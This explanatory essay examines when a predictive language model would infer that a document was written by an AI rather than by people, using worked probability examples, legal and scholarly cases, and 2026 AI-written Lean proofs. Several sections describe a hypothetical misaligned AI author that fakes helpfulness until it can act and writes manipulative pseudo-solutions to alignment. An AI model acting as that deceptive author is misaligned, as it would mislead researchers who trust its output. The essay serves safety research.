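# Text that is humanly achievable in each part but implausible as a whole

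## What does a predictor do when it is asked for a document?

A large language model is a computer program that estimates what is likely to come next in a text. Developers pre-train it on an enormous collection of books, web pages, articles and computer code, adjusting it to predict each next word as accurately as possible. To write, the program draws a next word from its estimates, adds it to the text and repeats. A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model. The assistants that most people use are base models that have been trained further on conversations.

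A predictor is a model that outputs the likely continuation of its context, which is all the text it has as input. Good predictions depend on who is writing, so a good predictor tends to infer the likely author of a document and continue as that author would. The author is usually a person. But some documents are too broad, too consistent, too long or too quickly finished to have come from any one person or team, even though a capable human could have written each part. The most likely author of such a document may be an AI, and nobody knows what that AI's aims would be.

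### Working out who is writing

A model isn't told during pre-training who wrote what, but *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) uses a toy encyclopedia to show why it might learn to infer this anyway. The encyclopedia has three types of author. One type believes a set of statements, another believes a different set, and the third believes everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article is a list of ten statements by a single author, with no byline. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles and trained a small neural network to predict them. The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but each article follows its author's beliefs, so the best way to predict the second half of an article is to infer the author's type from the first half.

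The network learned to do this. After five statements, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy on new articles. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type of author, it produced statements of that type 89% of the time, so the information about the author influenced what the network wrote.

Predicting ordinary text requires representing more than a type of author. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants. To continue the story well, a model has to represent what Linda and David each know and want, and what sort of story the implied author is telling. The paper uses "persona" for any character, human or not, that a model can write as.

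*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) extends the inference to the whole situation behind a text. When a user supplies a text, they narrow the predictor's expectations to the cases in which that text really occurred, which the paper calls conditioning. Further training can also narrow these expectations. Conditioning changes expectations about the past as well as the future. If someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was almost certainly there yesterday, so a predictor given a report of the find should expect an earlier burial. The predictor's conclusions also depend on the information it already has. Given that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a predictor with little information about him might infer that he has gone home to his family, while one with data showing that he grew up there might infer an earthquake.

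### Odds, and a child's letter

An author hypothesis is one possible source of a text. Two numbers settle how a predictor should weigh one such hypothesis against another. The prior odds are how likely the first is relative to the second before the text comes into it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the text is under the first than under the second. Bayes' rule combines them:

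odds after reading = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a child's letter has twenty words, five of them misspelled, and fourth-graders write four letters for every one written by first-graders. The prior odds that a first-grader wrote it are then 1 to 4. Lexercise's *Guidelines for interpreting the % of misspelled words in writing samples*, which draws on a 2012 study of 888 schoolchildren by Ruth Bahr and colleagues, puts the share of misspelled words at 23% in first grade (ages six to seven) and 9% in fourth grade. Each misspelled word therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.23/0.09, or about 2.6, in favour of a first-grader. Each correct word has a ratio of 0.77/0.91, or about 0.85, which slightly favours a fourth-grader. Multiplying the ratios for all twenty words gives about 8.9, so the odds after reading the letter are 8.9 × 1/4, or roughly 2.2 to 1 for a first-grader.

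The predictor then continues the letter. It need not commit itself to one child. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes a pre-trained model as a mixture over possible states of the author, which means that its forecast is an average of what each author would write next, weighted by how likely each author is:

P(next word | text) = Σ P(author | text) × P(next word | author, text)

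Before reading the letter, the predictor should have predicted mistakes in about 12% of the words. It should now give the twenty-first word about a 19% chance of containing a mistake.

A fourth-grader might make any of the five misspellings, and any one alone leaves a fourth-grader the more likely author. Together, the five make a fourth-grader the less likely author. The multiplication overstates the case because it treats the words as independent once the child's grade is fixed. A nine-year-old who misspells one word is more likely than classmates to misspell the next, so the true ratio would be smaller. The same caution applies to any argument that infers a document's author by multiplying probabilities across its parts.

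This account is an idealisation. A neural network need not keep a list of authors and multiply odds, and Hubinger and colleagues name several other things a language model might be, including a loose collection of heuristics. Andreas grants that real models infer authors less cleanly than the toy model did, since they can contradict themselves within a paragraph. Marks and colleagues are unsure how fully their version accounts for today's assistants. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger judged that one part of the 2023 argument had held up well: training on prediction alone has kept producing predictors, rather than agents with goals of their own, through a great deal of scaling. He was judging his own argument, and his verdict leaves open how well those predictors identify who is writing, which experiments on real models have to settle.

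### Getting useful work by predicting people

A pure predictor continues text rather than following instructions, so to get an essay from it, a user has to supply the beginning of a document that would, in the real world, have gone on to be that essay. Hubinger and colleagues tried this with a version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. They gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", alignment being the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. The model wrote that unfortunately no single solution exists. This was a sound prediction, since a real document with that title would very probably not have contained a solution. When they changed the heading to present the document as a technical report from ARC, a research organisation in the field, the model made what at least looked like an attempt. These were single samples from a model that had already had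 some training as an assistant, so they illustrate the idea but are weak evidence for it.

The 2023 proposal builds on this. If a predictor writes what the most likely author would write, a user can get good work from it by describing circumstances in which people would produce good work. Its main example is alignment research. The user conditions the predictor on capable researchers having had time, money and cooperation, then reads what it predicts they would have published. The approach is attractive because the source is human, and Hubinger and colleagues think the range of things people write, including rare and unusual people, is fairly safe to draw from.

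This sets a ceiling, which Hubinger and colleagues call the "max human" level: the best that any group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, for which they suggest five years. That is far above what an average person could produce. The method fails above this ceiling because, when asked for something no conceivable human society could achieve, the predictor will almost certainly predict that it came from an AI. Hubinger and colleagues accept this limit. They hope that the first models powerful enough to transform the world will have abilities below the ceiling, and that people can use those models to help align the next ones.

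### Why an AI author is a danger

In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was evidence of exceptional players, but by 2022 a strong enough game was almost certainly played by a computer. Hubinger and colleagues use this example to show that the same text can be evidence of different authors at different times. They expect the problem to grow because AI systems are writing more of the text that predictors learn from, which raises the prior odds of an AI author, and because excellent work becomes stronger evidence of an AI author as AI systems improve.

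Lucassen and Hubinger express the second effect in terms of odds in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (2022). Let x be the probability that the requested text would have been written without any AI behind it. Assume that a manipulative AI, if one existed, would make sure the text appeared, so the text's probability under that hypothesis is close to 1. The likelihood ratio is then about 1/x, so a text that people would produce one time in a thousand multiplies the odds of a manipulative AI by about a thousand. This is a strong assumption because it requires the AI to have both the ability and a reason to produce this particular text.

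The worry is that an AI author may be misaligned, meaning that it has aims its makers and users did not intend and would not endorse. Not every AI author would be, but evidence of skill does little to rule it out. In *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022), Jermyn imagines a prompt that introduces Alice, "the world's best alignment researcher". She might be what she claims to be, an overconfident human, or an AI with other aims that is playing along until it can act on them. Jermyn suggests adding 132 correct mathematical proofs by Alice to the prompt, which makes the overconfident human less likely. But the deceptive AI could have written the proofs just as well as the honest researcher, so they barely change the relative odds of those two.

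If the most likely author is a misaligned AI, the predictor outputs what it predicts that AI would write. Asked for a solution to alignment dated a year from now, it might produce a text designed to look like a solution and to manipulate its readers. The predictor does this without a goal of deceiving anyone, just as it misspelled words in the child's letter without a goal of making mistakes. It doesn't need to have been trained on text by such an AI, as long as it can represent the possibility that one exists.

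Hubinger and colleagues add that the predictor need not be very capable itself. They compare it to a human researcher doing their best to act exactly as a malign superintelligence would, whose advice nobody should trust even though the researcher is only human. They seem right about trust, but it is less clear how much damage would follow. Hubinger wrote in 2025 that a weak model would be very bad at the imitation. Its sabotage might be crude enough for a reader to catch. The 2023 paper assumes, for planning purposes and without measurements, that reading a text the model attributes to a malign superintelligence is always fatal.

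An improbable request can also fail harmlessly. A predictor may continue the opening of an astonishing document as if it were fiction, a joke, or a prompt written for a language model. The result is useless to the person who wanted the document, but no hidden aim shapes it.

### A whole that is too much

The max-human level measures what some group of people could do, given good conditions and enough time. A predictor estimates who probably produced the text it is given. A request can stay within the max-human level in every part and still describe a whole that no human source would be likely to produce. The relevant measure for the predictor is therefore joint plausibility, the probability that one human source, whether a person or a team, produced all the parts together.

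A handbook might have ten chapters in fields as far apart as heart surgery, maritime law, soil chemistry and medieval music, each as good as a leading specialist would write. Such specialists exist for every chapter, so a predictor given any single chapter would have no reason to infer any other kind of author. But when the whole handbook is in its context, the predictor has to infer a source that could have produced all ten.

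The handbook's breadth can make a single human author implausible, since hardly anyone is expert in ten unrelated fields. The chapters also do not read like the work of ten specialists if they all share one voice and one set of terms, never contradict each other and get every cross-reference right. Volume is weak evidence against human authorship for one ten-chapter book, but it would be strong evidence if the context showed that the same source had produced forty such books.

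The fourth strain is speed. Hubinger and colleagues noticed that a year's worth of research is less likely to appear overnight than over a year. A predictor can account for speed only if its context shows how long the work took, as when a commissioning letter dated Monday precedes a finished text dated Thursday. Without dates, the text could have taken any length of time to write.

An explanation that makes one feature of a document more plausible can make another less plausible. If ten specialists wrote the handbook, that would explain its breadth but make its consistency harder to explain. A strict editor could have made it consistent over several years, unless the dates rule out that much time.

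## Could one person have written all of it?

The simplest human source for the ten-chapter handbook is one person. The quickest way to estimate the probability that one person could write all of it is to multiply the probabilities for each chapter, but the result can be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

### Multiplying the parts

Events are independent if the occurrence of one makes no difference to the chances of the others. The probability that several independent events all happen is the product of their separate probabilities, a result known as the product rule:

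P(all ten chapters) = P(chapter 1) × P(chapter 2) × … × P(chapter 10)

Suppose that one educated person in a hundred could write any given one of the ten chapters. If the ten abilities are independent, the chance that a randomly chosen educated person has all of them is 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰. At those odds, it is very unlikely that even one such person has ever lived.

The abilities are not independent, though. The version of the rule that always holds uses conditional probabilities, where the bar means "given":

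P(all ten) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × …

Someone who can write the surgery chapter is probably clever, patient, well educated and practised at explaining things, which would also help with soil chemistry. The second factor is therefore larger than 1 in 100, and the later ones may be larger still. In the extreme case, everyone who could write one chapter could write all ten, and the joint probability would be 1 in 100. Dependence can also lower the joint probability, because training as a surgeon leaves less time to study maritime law. If that effect were strong enough, the joint probability would be lower than the product of the ten separate probabilities. Those ten probabilities are therefore compatible with almost any joint probability from 1 in 100 down to zero.

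A California robbery trial is the standard warning about multiplying probabilities. In 1964, someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. She and another witness described a white woman with blonde hair, and the other witness saw the woman leave in a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. Malcolm and Janet Collins roughly fitted the description, but the identifications were shaky. The prosecutor called a mathematics instructor to explain the product rule, then supplied six probabilities of his own. He supposed that one car in ten was partly yellow, one man in four had a moustache, one woman in ten wore a ponytail, one woman in three was blonde, one Black man in ten had a beard, and one couple in a thousand sharing a car was interracial. Their product was 1 in 12 million, and the jury convicted the couple.

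The Supreme Court of California reversed Malcolm Collins's conviction. Sullivan (1968) wrote for the court in *People v. Collins* that the prosecutor had offered no evidence for any of the six numbers and no proof that the traits were independent. For example, most men with beards also have moustaches. If all of them did, the factor of one in four for a moustache should have been one, and the product 1 in 3 million.

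Sullivan also found that the argument would have been mistaken even if every number had been right, because a description that fits one couple in 12 million can still fit more than one couple when millions of couples might have been in the area. Given that at least one couple matched, the chance that another did too rises above 40% as the number of possible couples approaches 12 million. Likewise, a low probability that any particular person could have written a document has to be weighed against the number of people who might have written it.

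Multiplying probabilities can give a sound result if the probabilities themselves are sound. The Supreme Court of California's *People v. Soto* (1999) describes a modified product rule for calculating the odds of a chance DNA match, which uses the figures most favourable to the accused within the scientifically supported range. Anyone calculating the odds against a human author could take the same precaution by assuming that success in one chapter raises the chance of success in the others by as much as the evidence allows.

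### Experts outside their own field

Scores on GPQA, a science test that Rein and colleagues published in 2024, measure a small version of the handbook problem. The test has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search would not be enough to answer them. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the human scores. People who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting mistakes that they identified in retrospect. Highly skilled people from outside the field averaged 34%, despite spending more than half an hour on average with unrestricted use of the web. Guessing among the four possible answers would have given 25%.

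Imagine a document that answers ten such questions in each of the three fields and gets at least nine right every time. If an author answers each question correctly with probability p, and the questions are independent, the chance of at least nine out of ten in one field is:

10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

This comes to 22% for a specialist (p = 0.74) and 0.042% for an outsider (p = 0.34). A specialist in one of the three fields is an outsider in the other two, so their chance of succeeding in all three is 0.22 × 0.00042 × 0.00042, or about 4 in 100 million. Someone with a specialist's ability in all three fields would succeed about 1.1% of the time.

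The likelihood ratio favours the all-round expert over the ordinary specialist by about 280,000 to 1, but the prior odds also matter. If there were fewer than one all-round expert for every 280,000 ordinary specialists, a very lucky specialist would still be the more likely author.

The calculation for the specialist also treats everyone as equally weak outside their own field, but 34% is only an average. Suppose there are ten million specialists and one in 10,000 of them is expert in all three fields, which would barely change the average. Of those 1,000 all-round experts, about 11 would produce a document this good. Among the other 9,999,000 specialists, about 0.4 would be expected to do so by luck. Multiplying the averages would therefore predict fewer than one successful author in the whole population, when the expected number is about 11, nearly all of them all-round experts. A few exceptional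 people can account for almost all of the probability, so the most important thing to find out is how many of them there are.

Publication records offer a rough guide to how many people have expertise in more than one field. *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026) looked at researchers in ecology, epidemiology and oncology who simulate large numbers of interacting individuals, such as animals or cells. Of 2,195 authors with at least two articles across these subfields since 2010, 91% had published in only one. Among ecology authors, 12% had also published in at least one of the other two. In a thousand random reassignments of articles to subfields, this share was typically between 64% and 69%.

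These researchers share a method, and all three subfields belong to biology, so crossing between them should be easier than crossing from surgery to maritime law. Yet someone who publishes in one subfield is less likely than chance would predict to publish in another, which is evidence against one author covering all three. But the data only show what researchers chose to work on, and some may have been able to do good work in a field they never entered.

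The economist Benjamin Jones has argued that such breadth is becoming harder to achieve because of what he calls the burden of knowledge. As a field accumulates results, newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute. They can study for longer, specialise more narrowly or depend more on colleagues. Jones found signs of all three in a 2009 study of US patents. Over time, inventors were older when they obtained their first patent, moved between technical fields less often and worked in larger teams.

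Jones and other researchers later compared millions of papers and patents with their authors' previous work. They found that the further a researcher had moved from that earlier work, the less impact the new work tended to have, and they named this the pivot penalty. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous review, praised the breadth of the method and the strength of the data. It also suggested other explanations for the pattern, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer, and questioned the choice to analyse journals rather than fields. Low impact is also an imperfect sign of low quality, since newcomers may do good work that few people in their new field notice.

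Both lines of research suggest that people who could write at a specialist's level in several distant fields are much rarer than general intelligence alone would predict. Neither measures how many people could do it in three fields, let alone ten.

Extending the test calculation from three fields to ten gives a specialist in one field about 1 chance in 10³¹. That is not a realistic estimate, because one of the assumptions is far more likely to be wrong. Perhaps the author had unacknowledged help or spent decades studying the other fields. Even someone with a specialist's ability in all ten would succeed only about 3 times in ten million, because scoring nine out of ten is hard for specialists too. But an author can check and revise, unlike someone taking a test, so this second figure is probably much too low for a book. How strongly the handbook's breadth counts against a single author depends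 on how good the chapters are and how much time the author had to write them.

### A long work without a mistake

A single author would explain why the handbook has one voice and one set of terms. It is less clear that one person could keep the whole book free of contradictions and wrong cross-references, because even someone who rarely makes mistakes will make some in a long enough book.

In 2005, the journal Nature measured the accuracy of encyclopedias by sending experts 50 pairs of science entries, one from Wikipedia and one from Encyclopædia Britannica, without telling them which was which. In the 42 usable reviews, the experts identified 123 factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Britannica, or about 2.9 per entry.

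Most passages would still have had no errors. If each entry had ten paragraphs, at least 297 of the 420 paragraphs (71%) would have been error-free.

To estimate the chance that the whole set would be free of errors, assume that errors occur independently and at the same average rate throughout. Their number then follows a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of independent events. If the expected number of errors in a piece of text is m, the chance of finding none is:

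P(no errors) = e⁻ᵐ

A typical Britannica entry has a 5% chance of being free of errors. For all 42 entries together, m is 123, so the chance that none contains an error is e⁻¹²³, or about 4 in 10⁵⁴, where e is a constant, about 2.718. Multiplying the chances for each part gives the same result whether the parts are entries, paragraphs or sentences.

The independence assumption fits Britannica's entries fairly well. It predicts that about two of the 42 would have no errors, and *Nature study measures Wikipedia against Britannica* (2005), an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, counted two. The assumption fits Wikipedia's entries less well. Wikipedia had 162 errors in its 42 entries, so about one entry should have had none, but The Signpost counted four. The entry on the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev had 19 errors. Wikipedia's errors were concentrated in some entries, as they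 would be if some entries had much more careful contributors than others.

Bunching across an entire work would change the answer far more. If a publisher were thorough enough to remove 99% of Britannica's errors, the expected number would fall to 1.23 and the chance of a flawless set would rise to 29%. Even if only one publisher in a million were that thorough, a randomly chosen publisher would have about a 3 in ten million chance of producing a flawless set, compared with 4 in 10⁵⁴ for a publisher with Britannica's 2005 error rate. As with the science test, an unusual human is a much better explanation for a flawless result than an ordinary human who got extraordinarily lucky.

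Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) disputed the count, arguing that dozens of the supposed errors were not errors and that reviewers had sometimes received excerpts or text combined from different articles. Nature (2006) stood by the comparison and noted that Britannica had challenged fewer than half of the reviewers' points. The dispute makes little difference here, because even if only 62 errors were real, the chance of a flawless set would be about 1 in 10²⁷.

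The definition of an error matters much more. The reviewers found only four serious errors in Britannica, such as misinterpretations of important concepts. By the same formula, a set with no serious errors has a probability of e⁻⁴, or about 1.8%, which is unusual but well within what an ordinary publisher might achieve. Avoiding contradictions is also easier than avoiding errors, because two chapters can contradict each other only where they cover the same fact, and even there they agree if they make the same mistake.

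The predictor also has to be able to detect the mistakes. If it can't distinguish a correct date from a plausible wrong one, it can't distinguish a chapter with no wrong dates from a chapter with three. A predictor with limited knowledge might miss small factual errors but still detect that two chapters use different names for the same thing.

### How much one person can write

Volume is a less clear limit on a single author than it might seem. *Too much of a good thing* (Wager, Singhvi and Kleinert, 2015) found that 99% of authors in four medical specialties had fewer than 20 publications over five years, but 24 authors had at least 25 in a single year.

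Ioannidis, Klavans and Boyack (2018), in *The scientists who publish a paper every five days*, searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for even more prolific people, those with more than 72 full papers in any calendar year from 2000 to 2016. They found more than 9,000, but 86% were in physics, where some projects list over a thousand team members as authors of every paper. After excluding physicists, names that several people might share, and various errors, they had 265 authors left.

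Even these people didn't write a whole paper every five days. Only 1.4% of their papers had a single author. The researchers asked those who had been this prolific in 2016 whether they met four standard criteria for authorship, which include helping to draft or revise the paper. Of the 27 who responded, 19 said they had not met at least one criterion in more than a quarter of their papers. A name on a paper can mean that someone led the laboratory or belonged to the project, so these records are weak evidence of how fast one person can write.

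Fanelli and Larivière (2016), in *Researchers' Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century*, studied more than 40,000 researchers who published between 1900 and 2013. In recent decades, researchers' names appeared on more papers early in their careers, but they also had more co-authors, and their individual output had not increased after adjusting for co-authorship.

AI tools have since weakened the connection between volume and human effort. Researchers share papers on the online archive arXiv before journals publish them. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that there used to be a recognisable practical limit on how quickly people could produce independent submissions, and that arXiv's volunteer moderators would restrict anyone well above it. Monthly submissions then nearly doubled, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026.

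On 1 October 2026, arXiv temporarily limited each submitter to two papers a month. The blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the limit applies to the person submitting a paper and not to all its authors, so members of large collaborations can take turns submitting. Submissions reached a record 42,152 that October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

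Forty long handbooks published under one name in 2010 would suggest a large team or a loose definition of authorship. The same output in 2026 could also come from one person using AI.

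## Could a team have written it?

Ten specialists could produce the ten-chapter handbook by writing one chapter each, even if no one person could write two. Publishers routinely commission books this way, so breadth alone is weak evidence against human authorship.

Hubinger and colleagues expect a capable predictor to represent the whole situation behind a text and not just one writer, so it should be able to allow for a team having written it.

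But while the handbook's breadth points to many authors, its unity, meaning its single voice and consistency, points to few. The predictor therefore has to ask how probable both features are together for each kind of human source, and add up the answers:

P(handbook | human) = Σ P(source) × P(breadth | source) × P(unity | source)

The formula assumes that breadth and unity are independent once the source is fixed. Here is an example with invented numbers:

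| Human source | Share of such sources | Chance of the breadth | Chance of the unity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One author | 50% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2 | 0.00000025 |
| Ten specialists, lightly edited | 49% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0000245 |
| Ten specialists, thoroughly edited | 1% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 5 | 0.001 |

Thoroughly edited teams are rare, but they account for about 98% of the total. If dates in the context leave no time for thorough editing, that row drops out and the total falls from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 40,000. The true fall would be larger, because a tight schedule would also make the cases in the other two rows less likely. The plausibility of a human source therefore depends mostly on how hard it is for a team to write as one author and how long that takes.

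### What agreement costs

Brooks (1974), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, drew on his experience of managing large software projects at IBM to explain why more people do not always finish a job sooner. Workers picking cotton can divide up a field and never speak to each other. Programmers have to make their parts fit together, so some of their time goes on training new colleagues and some on reaching agreement. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, the number of pairs among n people is:

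n(n − 1)/2

A team of three has three pairs of people who may need to coordinate, a team of ten has 45, and a team of a thousand has 499,500. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the team's size, while the amount of work to share stays the same. At some point, adding a person takes more of the team's time than it saves.

Brooks reports figures that Joel Aron, a manager at IBM, collected from nine large programming projects. Programmers wrote about 10,000 instructions per person-year on work with very few interactions, 5,000 on work with some and 1,500 on work with many. Coordination may not explain all of this difference, because programs with many interacting parts are probably harder to write even for one person.

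Talking more does not guarantee a unified result either. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks considered the most important quality of a system to be "conceptual integrity", meaning that its design reflects one consistent set of ideas. He wrote that such a design has to come from one person or a small group who agree.

A large project may also need more labour than a small team can supply in time. OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers, took roughly 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966, and more than 1,000 people worked on it at the peak. *The Mythical Man-Month* estimates that ten excellent people would have needed 5,000/(10 × 7 × 7), or about ten years, by which time the system might have been obsolete. This assumes that each is seven times as productive as an ordinary programmer, and that having fewer people to talk to makes them another seven times as productive.

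Brooks favoured Harlan Mills's proposal to organise programmers like a surgical team. One chief programmer designs and writes the system, with support from a deputy, an editor, a tester and several others. Ten people work on the system, but the design comes from one or at most two of them.

One writer could produce a handbook by interviewing ten specialists, writing every chapter and sending each one to the relevant specialist for correction. That would explain the breadth and the single voice without requiring improbable genius, since the writer only has to understand each field well enough to explain what a specialist has said. It would take a long time, though, because one person would have to write the whole book.

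The comparison with software probably overstates how hard it is for the team to coordinate. Parts of an operating system depend on each other constantly, whereas chapters on distant fields rarely overlap. The ten specialists can each follow a style sheet and deal with one editor, which takes ten conversations instead of the 45 needed for every pair to confer. The distance between the fields makes a single author implausible, but it also makes it easier for a team to avoid contradictions. Ten chapters on ten aspects of heart disease would be much harder to keep consistent, so a flawless version would be better evidence against a loosely organised team.

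### The marks that several hands leave

When a team does not work this closely, readers can often tell. The best-known case is the Pentateuch, the first five books of the Bible, which tradition attributes to Moses. Genesis begins with two accounts of creation. In the first, God makes plants, then animals, then men and women together. In the second, God makes a man, then trees, then animals, then a woman. The Hebrew name for God also changes, from Elohim to Yahweh Elohim.

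The flood story has similar joins. Noah takes one pair of every kind of animal in one passage and seven pairs of certain kinds in another. In one passage it rains for forty days, and in another the waters cover the earth for 150 days. Sorting the verses by these differences gives two nearly complete stories, each more consistent than the combined one. The differences also tend to occur together. The passages with one pair of each animal use the name Elohim for God, and the passages with seven pairs use Yahweh. A single writer might vary any one of these details, but has less reason to vary them all together.

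In the nineteenth century, Julius Wellhausen argued that editors had combined four main sources to make the first five books of the Bible. Scholars now disagree about how many sources there were and how the text came together, although most still separate a layer of priestly writing from the rest. Critics of this kind of analysis point out that one author can repeat a story on purpose, or change style with the subject.

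Testing such methods on a problem with a known answer helps show how far they can be trusted. In 2011, Moshe Koppel and three colleagues mixed passages from two other biblical books, Jeremiah and Ezekiel, and wrote a program to separate them again without telling it what either book was like. Relying partly on each passage's choice of synonyms, the program separated the books almost perfectly. Its division of the Pentateuch largely matched the scholars' division into priestly and other material.

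These methods are better at detecting several authors than at ruling them out. The editors of Genesis kept both versions of the flood story, but the editor of a modern handbook would try to remove every inconsistency of that kind. A copy-editor can standardise terms and spelling in a few weeks. Differences in how ten specialists build an explanation, or in what they assume a reader knows, are harder to remove without rewriting the chapters. If the handbook had none of these deeper differences, a predictor able to detect them should lower the probability it gives to ten separate writers much more than the probability it gives to one writer with ten advisers.

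### What large teams have achieved

The French *Encyclopédie* covered far more subjects than the handbook. Denis Diderot and Jean d'Alembert became its editors in 1747, and the last of its 17 volumes of text appeared in 1765. It has about 72,000 articles by more than 140 known contributors. One of them, Louis de Jaucourt, wrote about 17,000 articles, nearly a quarter of them all, so even a team this large depended heavily on one person.

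The *Encyclopédie* is far from uniform. Its contributors disagree with each other, its articles vary greatly in quality, and some cross-references lead to articles that don't exist. The editors achieved breadth over 18 years largely by not insisting on unity. They would have found it much harder to produce a work of the same size with one voice and perfect cross-references.

Mathematicians can't accept contradictions so easily. In the second half of the twentieth century, about a hundred of them classified the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large class of mathematical symmetries. By common estimates, their proof fills 10,000 to 15,000 pages across several hundred journal articles. They needed a shared plan, and in 1972 Daniel Gorenstein set out a 16-step programme for finishing the work.

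Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the classification of finite simple groups was complete, but the part on quasithin groups had a serious gap. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled it in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,200 pages. The work had taken about half a century, and for two decades of that time even experts could be mistaken about whether the proof had all its parts. Human teams can therefore produce very long works whose parts have to agree, but the known examples took decades and show signs of it, such as varying notation, overlapping papers and later repairs.

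Computers now make one kind of unity, logical consistency, easier for a team to achieve. seL4 is a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system, and its developers proved that its code does what its specification requires. They wrote the proof in Isabelle, a program that checks every logical step. Klein explains in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* that the proof has about 200,000 lines and was too large for any one team member to keep fully in their head. No one needed to, because Isabelle would reject a part that did not fit. A long formal proof without a logical error is therefore weak evidence of a single author, or of an author with superhuman care.

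### A proof of 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is written in Lean, which, like Isabelle, checks logical steps. It has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code. Five days later, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). It has a readable edition of about 300,000 lines and a compact edition of about 76,000.

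The seL4 project gives a rough idea of how much human work these lengths would represent. According to Klein, the verification took around 25 person-years, of which about 12 went on the kernel and most of the rest on tools and libraries. Dividing 200,000 lines by 25 gives 8,000 lines per person-year, and dividing by 12 gives about 16,700. The first rate is fairer because the 200,000 lines include the libraries.

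| Version of the proof | Lines | Person-years at 8,000 lines a year | Person-years at 16,700 lines a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17,374,215 | 2,172 | 1,040 |
| Readable rewrite | about 300,000 | 38 | 18 |
| Compact rewrite | about 76,000 | 9.5 | 4.6 |

More than 2,000 person-years is an enormous amount of work for a proof, but it is less than half the work IBM put into OS/360. The schedule is much harder to explain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, dates Alpöge's timeline from 6 October to 16 November, or 41 days. Doing 2,172 person-years of work in that time would take about 19,000 people, even if they lost no time to coordination, and they would form about 187 million pairs who might need to coordinate. Some of the groundwork may have begun earlier, but even a six-month schedule would require more than 4,000 people, compared with the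 hundred or so who classified the finite simple groups.

Assuming a constant rate may also overestimate what a large team could write. Brooks cites a study of programming projects in which effort grew as the number of instructions to the power 1.5. The original Riemann proof is about 87 times as long as the seL4 proof, so the same relationship would multiply the effort by about 810, to roughly 20,000 person-years. The study covered computer programs from the 1960s, not proofs, so this only illustrates the possible size of the effect.

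All these figures depend on treating a line of Lean as equal to a line of Isabelle, which it isn't. The two languages leave different amounts of detail to the computer, and a proof about an operating system involves different work from a proof about prime numbers. People also write lines of different lengths. Even within Lean, the original has nearly 230 times as many lines as the compact edition, although both prove the same theorems.

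Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that volunteers looked for lines in the original proof that the final theorems didn't need and found they could remove at most about 8%. Their shortened version never compiled. The final argument takes up 6.6% of the original, and most of the rest builds the mathematical tools it requires. Sernau's group had to restructure the proof to make it so much shorter.

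Other AI-written proofs have also been both very long and very fast to write. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* describes a formal proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, which mathematicians completed in two weeks with help from an AI called Gauss. It has more than 200,000 lines of Lean, roughly the length of the seL4 proof. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days. Humans had already proved both theorems on paper, so the results alone would have given a reader no reason to suspect an AI, but the length and dates of the Lean code would have revealed one.

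The Riemann hypothesis is different because nobody had proved it in more than 150 years of trying, so in 2026 a correct proof of any length would have suggested that an AI had helped. But that applies equally to the original and the compact edition. The difference between 2,172 person-years and 9.5 comes from the form of the proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that written versions of the original ran to more than 250,000 pages, at least 16 times the length of the classification of finite simple groups. By Jay's rough conversion, the compact edition would fill fewer than 1,300 pages, close to what Aschbacher and Smith wrote as a pair.

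Speed is weaker evidence against a human team when its members can work separately. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the original proof as correct the day after its release, by which time dozens of people had compiled all 17 million lines. Each could run the same check without consulting the others, so a predictor would be wrong to treat this fast result as superhuman.

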